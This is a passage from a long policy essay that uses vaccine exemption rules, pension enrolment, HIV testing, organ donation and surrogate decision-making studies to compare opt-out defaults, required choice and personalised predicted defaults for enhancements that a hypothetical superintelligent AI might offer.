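| Say one word | 1 | 990 | 1 | 990 |
| Attend one appointment | 5 | 950 | 40 | 600 |
| Attend two appointments | 10 | 900 | 80 | 200 |

If opting out takes one appointment, the AI still alters the minds of 50 salaried employees and 400 shift workers who object. It alters the mind of a shift worker whose objection scores 39 but not that of a salaried employee whose objection scores 6.

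Procrastination makes this worse, because people face the trouble of refusing now and the loss only later. If they gave the later loss half its proper weight, a single appointment would deter as many of them as two appointments do in the table. The model also leaves out people who never open the letter, who will stay in however easy it is to opt out.

School vaccination doesn't fit the model exactly, because parents have to do something either way. A child with neither the vaccines nor an exemption normally can't attend. If vaccinating takes trouble *v*, a parent claims an exemption when *L* + *v* > *c*, so some parents with no real objection will claim one to save time. KQED's *Beyond Abolishing the Personal Belief Exemption to Raise Vaccination Rates* described opting out in California before 2014 as easier than getting a child vaccinated. Making exemptions harder to get can usefully prevent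 these claims. An enhancement default would produce hardly any of them, since accepting would take no effort.

### States with easy and difficult exemptions

Every state requires vaccinations for school and allows medical exemptions, and most also allow non-medical exemptions for religious or personal reasons. *Vaccination Policies and Rates of Exemption from Immunization, 2005–2011* (Omer, Richards and colleagues, 2012) sorted states by how hard non-medical exemptions were to get. The criteria were whether parents could use a standard form or had to write a letter, whether the school or only the health department supplied the form, whether a notary had to witness it, and whether a letter needed particular wording.

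By 2011, 3.3 percent of children had non-medical exemptions in states where they were easy to get, 2.0 percent in medium states and 1.3 percent in difficult ones. Over the whole period, the rate in easy states was 2.31 times the rate in difficult states (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 3.85). The obstacles to getting an exemption are small, and none of them changes what a parent believes about vaccines.

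An earlier paper by Omer's team, *Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements* (2006), found that whooping cough among people aged 18 or under was 53 percent more common in states that granted exemptions easily, after adjusting for demographic differences. The confidence interval was wide, from 10 to 114 percent.

Comparisons between states can mislead, because a state with many reluctant parents may also elect legislators who make exemptions easy. Changes within one state are better evidence. In 2011 Washington began requiring parents who wanted an exemption to discuss the benefits and risks of vaccination with a health care provider and get the provider's signature. The exemption rate fell by 40 percent, or 2.9 percentage points, according to The Hospitalist's *Clarify medical exemptions to protect communities*. But making exemptions harder to get doesn't seem to stop objections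 from spreading. Among the states Omer and colleagues studied, exemptions grew by 8 percent a year even where they were difficult to get.

### California closes one exit after another

California adopted a similar counselling rule, AB 2109, in 2014. Parents, who had previously needed only to write a short statement, now had to see a clinician first unless their objection was religious. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Vaccine opt-outs dropped slightly when California added more hurdles* that the share of kindergartners with exemptions fell from 3.3 to 2.7 percent, a drop of a little under a fifth.

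Some of those parents may have changed their minds after talking to the clinician, and others may have decided that the visit was too much trouble. The figures don't separate the two groups, which matters because a parent who gave up still objects. The researchers themselves wrote of raising "the opportunity cost of vaccine exemptions", according to Medscape's *California Tightens Scrutiny of Medical Vaccine Exemptions*.

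The rule did little about schools where many families refused. *Mandatory Health Care Provider Counseling For Parents Led To A Decline* (Jones, Buttenheim and colleagues, 2018) reports that clustering fell less than the overall exemption rate. The chance that an exempt child would meet another exempt child at school had risen from 10 percent in 2001 to 16 percent before the rule, and fell only to 15 percent afterward. That would be expected if parents with firm objections, whom an extra appointment won't deter, tend to choose the same schools.

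After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, California went further and ended all non-medical exemptions from 2016, under a law called SB 277. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compared California with a mix of other states weighted to match its earlier record. Measles vaccination rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to that mix. Non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4.

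Many families switched from non-medical to medical exemptions, which the average does not show. *Do Stricter Immunization Laws Improve Coverage?* (Richwine, Dor and Moghtaderi, 2019) found that in counties where non-medical exemptions had been common, they fell by 3.4 points while medical exemptions rose by 2.1. According to California Health and Human Services, the number of kindergartners with medical exemptions rose from 931 in 2015 to 4,812 in 2018, an increase that is unlikely to reflect a change in children's health.

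*Elimination of Nonmedical Immunization Exemptions in California and School-Entry Vaccine Status* (Delamater, Pingali and colleagues, 2019) helps show where the gain in coverage came from. In the law's first year, the share of kindergartners without all their vaccines fell by 2.73 percentage points, from 7.15 to 4.42 percent. The share admitted on condition that they catch up fell by 2.52 points. Exemptions for personal belief fell by 1.81 points, so other ways of entering school without all the vaccines must have risen by about 1.60 points. On these figures, most of the improvement was among children who were behind with their vaccines, not children whose parents refused them. The number admitted on condition had also begun to fall the year before the law took effect.

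California responded by restricting medical exemptions too. Since 2021 doctors have had to issue them through a state database and follow set criteria, and the state reviews them at schools where coverage is below 95 percent. By 2024–25 only 0.1 percent of kindergartners had a permanent medical exemption, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*. But the law doesn't require vaccines for home-based private schools or for independent study outside a classroom, and unvaccinated children can still receive their special education services. The share of kindergartners who lacked vaccines and were in one of these groups rose from 0.5 percent in 2016–17 to 3.1 percent. In El Dorado County 95.6 percent of children in classroom-based schools had all their vaccines, compared with 39.6 percent in virtual schools.

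Not all of these families are refusing vaccines, because independent study expanded during the pandemic for other reasons. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no increase in homeschooling linked to the law. Parents also don't always find a substitute for non-medical exemptions. After New York ended them in 2019, medical exemptions there did not rise, according to *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake*.

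California's strict rules probably raised coverage. In 2024–25, 96.1 percent of its kindergartners had the measles vaccine, compared with 92.5 percent nationally. But parents of a healthy child can now refuse the vaccine only by keeping the child out of the classroom, which usually means an adult has to be home on weekdays. A family that needs two wages can't easily do that, however strongly it objects.

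### Australia makes refusal expensive

Australian parents who objected to vaccination could once keep their family benefits if a doctor or nurse counselled them and signed a form. In January 2016 the "No Jab, No Pay" policy ended that exemption. Parents who refused lost childcare subsidies and a tax supplement, which could be worth thousands of dollars a year. Coverage among five-year-olds rose from about 93 percent to nearly 95 percent over the next few years, but the government also paid for catch-up vaccines, so the rise wasn't due to the penalty alone.

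In 2020 Brynley Hull and colleagues reported on Australians aged 10 to 19 who had missed their second measles vaccine. Within two years, 29 percent of those in the poorest areas had caught up, compared with 8 percent in the richest. Some of the poorer families had probably never objected and had just missed an appointment, so the policy helped them. Among families who did object, the penalty was greatest for those who most needed the money, while wealthy families that received no benefits lost no money by refusing.

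### Exemptions in 2025 and 2026

US vaccine exemptions are at a record high. *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updated in August 2026, puts them at 4.2 percent of kindergartners in 2025–26, or about 155,000 children, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier. Exemptions rose in 41 states and exceeded 5 percent in 24. Non-medical exemptions account for the entire increase since 2019–20, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Over the same period, measles vaccination fell from 95.2 to 92.4 percent, below the roughly 95 percent generally needed to prevent outbreaks.

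States have also been making it easier to opt out. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* reports that at least nine have loosened non-medical exemptions since 2025, some by cutting paperwork. Texas now lets parents download its exemption form, though they still need a notary. Florida's legislature considered a new exemption for reasons of conscience, described in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), but the wider campaign there to end school vaccine mandates has failed for now. In West Virginia, the governor ordered officials to allow religious exemptions in January 2025. The state's health department processes the requests, but its board of education tells counties not to accept them, so a parent can complete the procedure and still not know whether their child is exempt.

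The federal government supports parents who refuse vaccines for their children. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), an executive order of 10 August, commits federal programmes to "maximal parental choice" and recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. It advises states to review their school vaccine requirements and tells the Attorney General to support legal challenges over exemptions. The order can't remove the requirements, because states set them.

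The Supreme Court has so far let strict states refuse religious exemptions from vaccine requirements. On 3 December 2026 it turned down a father in Maine who wanted one for his son, according to *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026). Newsweek's *The States Where Parents Can’t Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that he had been unable to enrol the boy in public school since August and was paying for remote lessons.

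### What could justify the trouble

The main justification for making vaccine refusal difficult is that refusal can harm others. A child with measles can infect a baby too young for the vaccine or a classmate whose immune system is too weak for it. The CDC had counted 2,566 measles cases in 2026 by mid-August, more than in all of 2025 (HealthDay's *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows*), and the United States has since lost its measles elimination status.

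The standard economic approach is to set the exit cost equal to *e*, the expected harm each refusal does to other people, so that the refuser takes that harm into account. If *e* is zero, the exit cost should be zero too. Even when *e* is large, friction is a crude way to apply this rule. Hours spent in a waiting room don't compensate anyone for the harm, and in the example above, the same appointment costs a shift worker eight times what it costs a salaried employee.

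Some states limit opting out according to the danger it poses to others. According to *Exemptions Permitted for State Childcare and School (K–12) Immunization Requirements*, Washington allows personal-belief exemptions, but not for the measles vaccine. Virginia allows them only for the vaccine against HPV, which doesn't spread in classrooms. Some states keep exempt children at home during an outbreak, which restricts them only while they are likely to endanger others.

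Tetanus is an exception, because people catch it from bacteria in soil and not from each other. Every state still requires the vaccine, and preventing harm to others can't justify that requirement. The justification has to be that young children can't decide for themselves and need protection from a parent's mistake, which doesn't apply to adults deciding about their own bodies.

Refusing the ageing treatment mostly affects the person who refuses, though relatives will grieve and taxpayers may have to fund years of care. But accepting it also burdens others. On Bostrom's figures, a treated person would have about 35 times as many years left to live, and would need housing and public services throughout. If the burden on others justifies making refusal difficult, it might justify making acceptance even more difficult.

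Making it harder to opt out is a poor way to protect people from carelessly giving up centuries of life, though that worry is serious. It stops considered objections as readily as careless ones. A careless refusal is also easy to correct later, except for someone close to death. That exception is a good reason to explain the stakes clearly, but it doesn't justify requiring a form.

So refusing the ageing treatment should be as easy as accepting it would be under an opt-in rule. People should be able to refuse with one word, through any channel the AI uses to reach them. Under the default, refusing will still be slightly harder than accepting, since silence counts as acceptance.

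Making it somewhat harder to opt out might be fair if an enhancement protects other people. An alteration that stopped people from passing on respiratory infections would resemble a vaccine, and researchers could measure how much illness each refusal caused. The AI might argue that the cognitive change also protects others, because people who control their anger commit less violence. But that argument would depend on predicting how unaltered people will behave, and most of those who refused would never have hurt anyone. Almost any trait affects other people somehow, so if such predictions were enough, the AI could make nearly every refusal difficult. Before doing so, it should have to show that refusal causes substantial harm and that no milder measure, such as acting only against people who become violent, would prevent it.

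### Four ways to refuse

Thaler and Sunstein call friction "sludge" when it keeps people from getting what would make them better off by their own judgement. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring cancelling to be at least as simple as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds the next year.

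Sludge can be defended on reasonable grounds. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an ordeal, such as a long wait for a benefit, can direct help to the people who want it most, because others won't bother. This works only if the ordeal is about equally hard for everyone. In 2019 Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested the idea by studying closures of US Social Security offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent. The fall was largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions, so the extra trouble did not simply screen out those with the weakest claims.

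An AI could choose among several procedures for refusing an enhancement.

| Procedure | What it is for | Whom it burdens most |
|---|---|---|
| One-step refusal | Recording a decision | People who never saw the notice |
| Waiting period | Preventing rash decisions | People who have to come back and confirm |
| Counselling | Correcting mistaken beliefs | People short of time, or afraid to contradict an expert |
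| Yearly renewal | Checking that the person still objects | People who are ill, disorganised or often move house |

A waiting period makes sense before an irreversible decision, such as accepting the cognitive change. If the AI imposes a wait at all, it should do so before treatment, not before accepting a refusal.

Counselling has the best evidence behind it, since exemptions fell in both Washington and California after it became compulsory. An AI could offer it at home, at any hour and in any language, which would remove most of the lost wages and travel. But a conversation with an AI would be much harder to resist than ten minutes with a busy clinician. The AI could reduce that pressure by recording the refusal first and offering the conversation afterwards, so that people who didn't want to argue could leave.

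Yearly renewal is the most dangerous of these burdens when the treatment is permanent, even though it looks the lightest. Suppose that each year a person has a 5 percent chance of forgetting to renew or being too ill to do it. The chance of still being unenhanced after *n* years is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below half in the fourteenth year and to 36 percent by the twentieth. Expiry dates are less of a problem for vaccine exemptions because a lapse doesn't lead to automatic vaccination. According to the California Department of Public Health, medical exemptions from before 2021 lapse when a child moves up to the next range of grades, but the parents then face a demand for paperwork. If the AI wanted to know whether people had changed their minds, it could ask them every year and treat no reply as a continuing refusal.

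## Requiring people to choose instead of setting a default

An AI that can ask people every year whether they still refuse a treatment can also ask them before it treats anyone. It would then need a default only for people who didn't answer. Institutions already ask people to choose, with varying degrees of pressure. Symons and Poulden (2022), in *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure*, propose requiring Australians, who must vote by law, to state at federal elections whether they want to donate their organs. A prompted choice lets people skip the question. MacKay and Saylor, in *Nudging in Donation Policies*, call the compulsory version mandated active choice and the optional one voluntary active choice. An institution can also frame either kind of question to favour one answer, for instance by first telling people how many patients die waiting for an organ.

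### When choosing is worth the trouble

In 2009 Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, worked out when an employer should make new staff choose a savings rate instead of setting one for them. In their model, each employee has a best savings rate, *s*, which the employer doesn't know. An employee whose default rate is *d* loses an amount *L* every month until they change it:

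*L* = κ(*s* − *d*)².

The constant κ sets how much a mismatch matters. Because the gap is squared, a default twice as far from an employee's best rate costs that employee four times as much. Changing the rate takes effort, more in a busy month than in a quiet one, so employees wait for a month when the effort falls below some cutoff. If *P* is the chance of such a month, they wait (1 − *P*)/*P* months on average. Required choice makes them act at once, however busy they are. It leaves an employee better off when

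*L* × (1 − *P*)/*P* > *E* − *E*₀,

where *E* is the average effort of choosing in any month and *E*₀ is the average in months quiet enough for the employee to act. In words, choosing at once is better when waiting costs more than the effort it saves.

Procrastinators, who underweight later losses, wait too long. Suppose the effort varies evenly from 0.25 to 1.75 units and a wrong default costs 0.3 units a month. The model then gives these total losses:

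| Employee | Expected loss with a default | Expected loss with required choice |
|---|---|---|
| The default is exactly right | 0 | 1 |
| The default is wrong, and the employee doesn't procrastinate | 0.90 | 1 |
| The default is wrong, and the employee gives later losses half their weight | 1.14 | 1 |

A default works best when one setting suits nearly everyone, while requiring a choice works best when people's needs differ and they put things off. Carroll and colleagues also found cases in which the best default is an extreme one, such as saving nothing, because the employees it suits worst then opt out quickly. Thaler and Sunstein suggest picking the rule with the fewest opt-outs, which would wrongly rule out such a default.

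By this reasoning, a default looks suitable for the ageing treatment, since most people who want it want much the same thing. It doesn't look suitable for the cognitive change, because a student might want a better memory, someone with a painful past might want a worse one, and a novelist might dread steadier attention.

But the model assumes that an employee who delays still reaches the right savings rate in the end. Someone who puts off refusing the cognitive change until after the treatment date never can. A simpler comparison is more useful for a permanent treatment. Let *m* be the fraction of people whom the default would alter although they would have refused if asked, *H* the harm to each of them, and *c* the cost to each person of answering. Asking is better when

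*m* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose that answering takes ten minutes and that the default would change only one person in a hundred who didn't want it. Asking everyone would then take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, for each unwanted change it prevented. A permanent, unwanted change to someone's mind is surely worse than 17 hours of inconvenience. Even if the default changed only one unwilling person in a thousand, asking would be better as long as that change was worse than a week of inconvenience. This calculation leaves out people who would have been glad of the change but carelessly say no, though they can usually ask for it later.

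Required choice also has an advantage over opt-in. Under an opt-in rule, some people who want the ageing treatment would put off asking for it and die before they did. Asking everyone directly would save many of them without treating anyone who stayed silent.

### What happened when institutions asked

Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had unintentionally required new employees to choose whether to join its pension plan. Until November 1997, they had to return a form within 30 days stating their choice. The company then replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call to join. After three months, 69 percent of the employees who had to return the form had joined, compared with 41 percent of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half,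 as more of the later group joined.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. Employees who had to answer immediately chose, on average, about the same savings rate that the later group took up to 30 months to reach. Moving from paper to telephone may have discouraged some people from joining, but the company improved the plan at the same time, which would have made the benefit of asking look smaller.

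*Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports a trial in an American emergency department that compared required choice with both kinds of default. Staff offered patients a rapid HIV test using one of three wordings, chosen at random. Under opt-in, staff said that patients could let them know if they wanted a test. Under required choice, they asked, "Would you like a test today?" Under opt-out, they said, "You will be tested unless you decline." Among the 4,800 patients who were offered no money, about 38 percent accepted under opt-in, 51 percent under required choice and 66 percent under opt-out. Required choice raised acceptance about as much as paying patients $5 under the opt-in wording.

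If the three groups were alike, the results divide every 100 patients into four kinds. About 38 would take the test under any wording, and 34 would refuse under any wording. Another 13 would take it if asked but wouldn't volunteer, so required choice helps them. The other 15 would not agree if asked, but staff would test them under an opt-out rule. That may well be good for them, since an HIV test does little harm and can save a life. If the AI used an opt-out rule for the cognitive change, it would permanently alter the minds of those 15 people, even though they would have said no if asked.

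Requiring a yes-or-no answer doesn't always raise acceptance. Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine deciding whether to become organ donors. About 42 percent were willing when they had to opt in, compared with 79 percent when they had to say yes or no. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, tested this with real decisions by letting 1,043 Massachusetts residents change their status on the state's donor register. Among the 377 who weren't yet donors, the registration rate was 2 to 4 percentage points lower with a compulsory yes-or-no question than with a box to tick, a difference that could easily be due to chance. California, New York and Hawaii had each switched between the two kinds of question on their driving licence forms, and the average effect was close to zero.

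The most likely explanation is that drivers saw the question either way. The company's later employees had to remember to ring a number. Emergency patients under the opt-in wording were told about the test but had to ask for it themselves. Requiring a choice therefore makes the most difference when people would otherwise never get round to answering. That would probably happen with a treatment they could request at any time.

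### People who don't answer

Even at the company Carroll and colleagues studied, 5 percent of new employees never returned the form, although it came in a packet with documents they were legally obliged to complete. The company left them out of the pension plan, so the required choice had a hidden opt-in default.

The Dutch donor register, by contrast, writes to people when they turn 18, explains their options and records those who don't reply as having "no objection" to donation. According to Holland Times' *Organ donor numbers are on the rise*, about 4.8 million people had agreed to be donors, and about 3.3 million were donors because they hadn't replied. Together they made up 58 percent of Dutch adults, and the second group alone made up nearly a quarter. An AI that copied this system might write to everyone and still enhance about a quarter of the adult population without an answer from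 them.

Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, points out that a real requirement to choose presumably needs a noticeable penalty for not answering. MacKay and Saylor describe the defence that such penalties override only a person's choice not to state a preference, and that this choice matters much less than what happens to the person's body. That is a fair defence of a small penalty, but the AI hardly needs one if it leaves people who don't answer untreated, because those who want the treatment already have a reason to reply.

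The AI could also ask again, since many people who decline once are evidently willing to reconsider. In Kessler and Roth's experiment, 27 percent of people who weren't donors signed up when asked, although all of them could have registered when they got their licence or identity card. Fewer than 1 percent of existing donors withdrew.

Repeatedly asking people to accept enhancement is less fair when they can reverse a refusal but not an acceptance. If 10 percent of the people still refusing accepted each year, about 65 percent of those who refused at first would have accepted within ten years, and none of them could undo it. People should therefore be able to tell the AI to stop asking, and still be free to raise the subject themselves.

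### Wording the question

Even without a default, how people are asked can affect what they choose. In Ontario, staff ask people about organ donation when they renew a driving licence. Customers who came only for the licence are unprepared, and in Smith School of Business' *To boost organ donations all it takes is a nudge*, the researcher Robitaille explains that people put off a decision when they feel they haven't thought enough about it. A trial there added short statements to the top of the registration form. MacKay and Saylor report that people were 2.1 times as likely to register when the statement appealed either to their emotions or to returning a favour.

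Some wording helps people decide for good reasons by telling them what they are agreeing to. In part of Kessler and Roth's experiment, people who saw a list of the organs they could donate were about 12 percentage points more likely to register, though that estimate is imprecise. A superintelligent AI could find far more effective wordings than any of these, and some would persuade people without informing them. One safeguard would be to put two fair versions of the question to randomly chosen groups before treating anyone. If the versions produced very different answers, many people's preferences would be too weak to justify a permanent change.

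One clear advantage of a yes-or-no question is that "no" is a clearer refusal than an empty box. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people what relatives should do with the organs of someone who died without registering. If the person had left a box blank, 38 percent favoured donation, compared with 27 percent if the person had chosen "no". Kessler and Roth consider this a possible drawback because it could reduce the supply of organs. For enhancement it would be a benefit, because the AI would be less able to treat a refusal as an oversight.

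### The wish not to choose

Many people would rather leave some decisions to others. Sunstein's *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* gives the example of a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route to take to the airport. The passenger may hate the question, because knowing the way is the driver's job. Sunstein therefore counts forced choosing as paternalistic. In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, he instead recommends "simplified active choosing", which means asking people but letting them fall back on a default if they prefer.

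He is right that answering questions takes time and attention, and an AI that demanded a decision about every small improvement would soon become annoying. But his taxi passenger has already asked for a ride and named a destination, while an enhancement default would change people who have neither asked for enhancement nor said what they want.

The AI can respect the wish not to choose by offering a third answer, "decide for me". The Dutch organ donor register lets people leave the decision to someone else. According to the Dutch magazine LINDA, 11.3 percent of those who had recorded a choice soon after the law changed in 2020 did so. Unlike ignoring a letter, picking that answer gives someone the authority to decide. People should be able to name a friend or a doctor, not only the AI, because the AI might be judging its own recommendation.

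### Can people judge a treatment nobody has tried?

Carroll and colleagues accept that a good default can work better than required choice when the planner knows more than the chooser. Employees tend to choose investments badly, but they seem to have a reasonable idea of how much to save. In one survey, the saving rate they considered ideal averaged 14 percent of pay, close to what many financial experts would recommend. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employees to choose how much to save but giving them a default set of investments.

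The ageing treatment allows a similar division. The person knows better than the AI whether they want centuries of life, so the AI could ask them whether to stop their ageing, then use its greater knowledge of cells to choose the dose. The cognitive change is harder to divide up. How much calmer or more attentive to become isn't a technical detail, and nobody can know beforehand what thinking with the altered mind will be like. A default tailored to each person might account for differences between people, but the AI wouldn't know whether any given person had agreed to the change.

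Saunders argues that ignorance is no reason to prefer required choice to opt-out. People can tick a box without understanding it, as they do with website cookies, so an active yes may be uninformed too. Supporters of required choice usually reply that a campaign would educate the public first. But the same campaign, with the same letter to every person, could accompany an opt-out rule. If it worked, people who stayed silent would be informed too, and objectors would have to return the same form under either rule. Saunders concludes that either both systems are justified or neither is.

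Saunders's argument shows that a ticked box isn't enough, and that it's unfair to compare a well-explained required choice with a badly explained default. But no campaign reaches everyone. Under opt-out, the AI would treat people who never understood the letter, whereas under required choice it could leave them alone until they answered. Saunders acknowledges in a note that supporters of required choice would presumably want silence to mean no donation. He also argues that leaving a dead body alone isn't an option, because somebody has to do something with it. That argument doesn't carry over to enhancement, because the AI can leave a living adult alone, usually safely.

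Someone might still agree to a permanent change just to get rid of the question. The AI could guard against this by asking again after a waiting period before acting on a yes.

For adults who can answer, requiring a choice is therefore better than making enhancement the default whenever a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, as long as the AI does not enhance anyone who doesn't answer. The advantage disappears if mistakes are trivial. Suppose that anyone could fully undo a harmless change in ten minutes, the same time it takes to answer the question. Even if half the population disliked the change and undid it, the default would take an average of five minutes per person, while asking everybody would take ten.

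## Defaults predicted for each person from their own data

A superintelligent AI might be able to guess most people's answers without asking them. It could study a person's messages, purchases and medical records, predict whether that person would want the ageing treatment, and act on the prediction unless the person objected. A default set this way for each person is called a personalised default. It might suit people almost as well as asking them would, without taking up their time.

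### How a personalised default works

The AI gathers data about a person, predicts what they would choose or what would benefit them, and sets the default to match. It then tracks whether they keep the default and uses that to improve its next prediction. For example, it would give a treatment date to someone who had volunteered for several trials of anti-ageing drugs, but not to someone who had often written that eighty years are enough.

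Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, pointed out that families already do something similar, as when one spouse orders for the other in a restaurant after years of shared meals. An institution can base a default on a person's own past choices or on those of similar people, and keep updating it. Sunstein concluded that accurate personalised defaults have almost all the advantages of making people choose, as long as people can opt out and whoever sets the defaults is trustworthy. The exception he noted is that people don't learn from choices they never make.

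In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the legal scholars Porat and Strahilevitz proposed a way to make these predictions. A million Americans, whom they call "guinea pigs", would receive modest pay, thorough information and plenty of time to choose the contract terms they wanted. Everyone else would by default get the terms chosen by the guinea pigs most like them in personality, background and behaviour. The same method could work for dividing the estates of people who die without a will. Studies have found that 55 percent of married fathers but only 34 percent of married mothers leave everything to their spouse, so a single rule suits one sex better than the other.

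Organ donation was harder to predict. In a pilot survey of about 340 people, social conservatives were less likely to be donors, but social conservatism explained only 9 percent of the variation. Porat and Strahilevitz thought this was probably too little to justify giving people different defaults.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) applies the idea to AI. A "choice engine" uses information about a person to recommend an option or enrol them in one. It might only advise, or it might make options it rates as bad harder to choose. Sunstein's main argument is that uniform policies often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels, for example, seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. A choice engine could direct help to those who need it.

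Sunstein tried out the idea by telling ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asking which breed to get. The answer matched his tastes almost perfectly, except that it put golden retrievers first and he prefers Labradors. That hardly matters in a list of suggestions, but a default would have given him a golden retriever. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he still defends choice engines, but warns that badly informed or self-interested people could use them to exploit others.

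### How many mistakes it could prevent

Suppose that 70 of every 100 people want a treatment and the AI enrols everyone by default. If a fifth of the 30 who don't want it opt out, 24 still receive it. If the AI instead sets each person's default using a prediction that is right for 90 people in 100, it gives 10 people the wrong default. If a fifth of them switch, 8 end up with the wrong outcome.

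| What the AI does with people who say nothing | Placed wrongly | Correct the mistake | End up with the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats nobody | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Treats everybody | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Follows a prediction that is right for 71 in 100 | 29 | About 6 | About 23 |
| Follows a prediction that is right for 90 in 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If the AI treats everybody, it is right for 70 percent of people and wrong for 30 percent. A prediction that is right for 90 percent of people prevents two-thirds of those mistakes, but one that is right for 71 percent prevents almost none.

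The kind of mistake also matters. If the 90 percent predictor is equally accurate for people who want the treatment and people who don't, it initially leaves out 7 of the first group and treats 3 of the second. But it could also be right about all 70 willing people and wrong about 10 of the 30 unwilling ones. It would still be 90 percent accurate, but it would assign a permanent treatment to a third of the people who didn't want it.

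The AI could guard against this by treating silent people only when it was sure enough that they would want it. The earlier comparison of the two kinds of mistake also applies to one person, so if unwanted treatment is 19 times as bad as missing out, the AI would have to be more than 95 percent sure. This cutoff is an advantage over a single default, which treats either every silent person or none. Even so, among a million people who each had a 96 percent chance of wanting the treatment, about 40,000 would not want it.

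### How well anyone can predict another person's wishes

Most of the evidence concerns patients who are too ill to decide for themselves. Doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates did no better when patients had chosen them or discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. In studies covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates' median accuracy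 was 71 percent.

Surrogates may know a patient's wishes and still wrongly predict what the patient would choose. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from differences between the surrogate's and the patient's attitudes to risk.

Surrogates can also be accurate overall and still fail to identify the people who would refuse. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a drug that dissolves blood clots after a stroke. The surrogates guessed correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

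Researchers have proposed computer models that might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, then use the patterns to predict what an unconscious patient would want. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained further on the patient's own data, which could include emails, social media posts and medical records.

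Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype of their personalised predictor by April 2026, when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The nearest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp and colleagues report that its model's average accuracy was 70.6 percent, about as good as a relative's or slightly better. Two of the model's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalised predictor was feasible. The model learned from survey answers, so it doesn't show what a model could learn from someone's own writing.

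Language models have come closer to imitating particular people in ordinary surveys. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a model the transcripts and had it answer questions as each person would. The model matched about 69 percent of people's answers. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched about 81 percent of their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 85 percent, which is the first figure divided by the second.

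Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that we can learn little about the medical proposal from this result. Park's model was given a whole interview as input, whereas the proposed predictor would be trained on years of scattered messages. Marchegiani adds that so much text wouldn't fit in a current model's input, but that limit may not last.

A larger test was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing Americans with their "digital twins", language models given extensive data about each person. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins were better at imitating people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

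A superintelligent AI would presumably predict people's preferences much better than any of these models, but those preferences might still change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Porat and Strahilevitz expect people's preferences to be fairly steady because adult personality is, and personality does change little over nine years. But the link between earlier and later personality is much weaker over several decades, and the ageing treatment would last for centuries.

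### Whom the prediction misses

Suppose two seventy-year-old widowers both exercise, take vitamins and read about longevity, and nearly everyone with records like theirs wants the ageing treatment. The AI therefore gives both men a treatment date. But one of them promised his wife that he wouldn't stay long after her, and he has never written this down or told anyone else. More shopping records or medical tests wouldn't help the AI, because they don't contain his reason for refusing.

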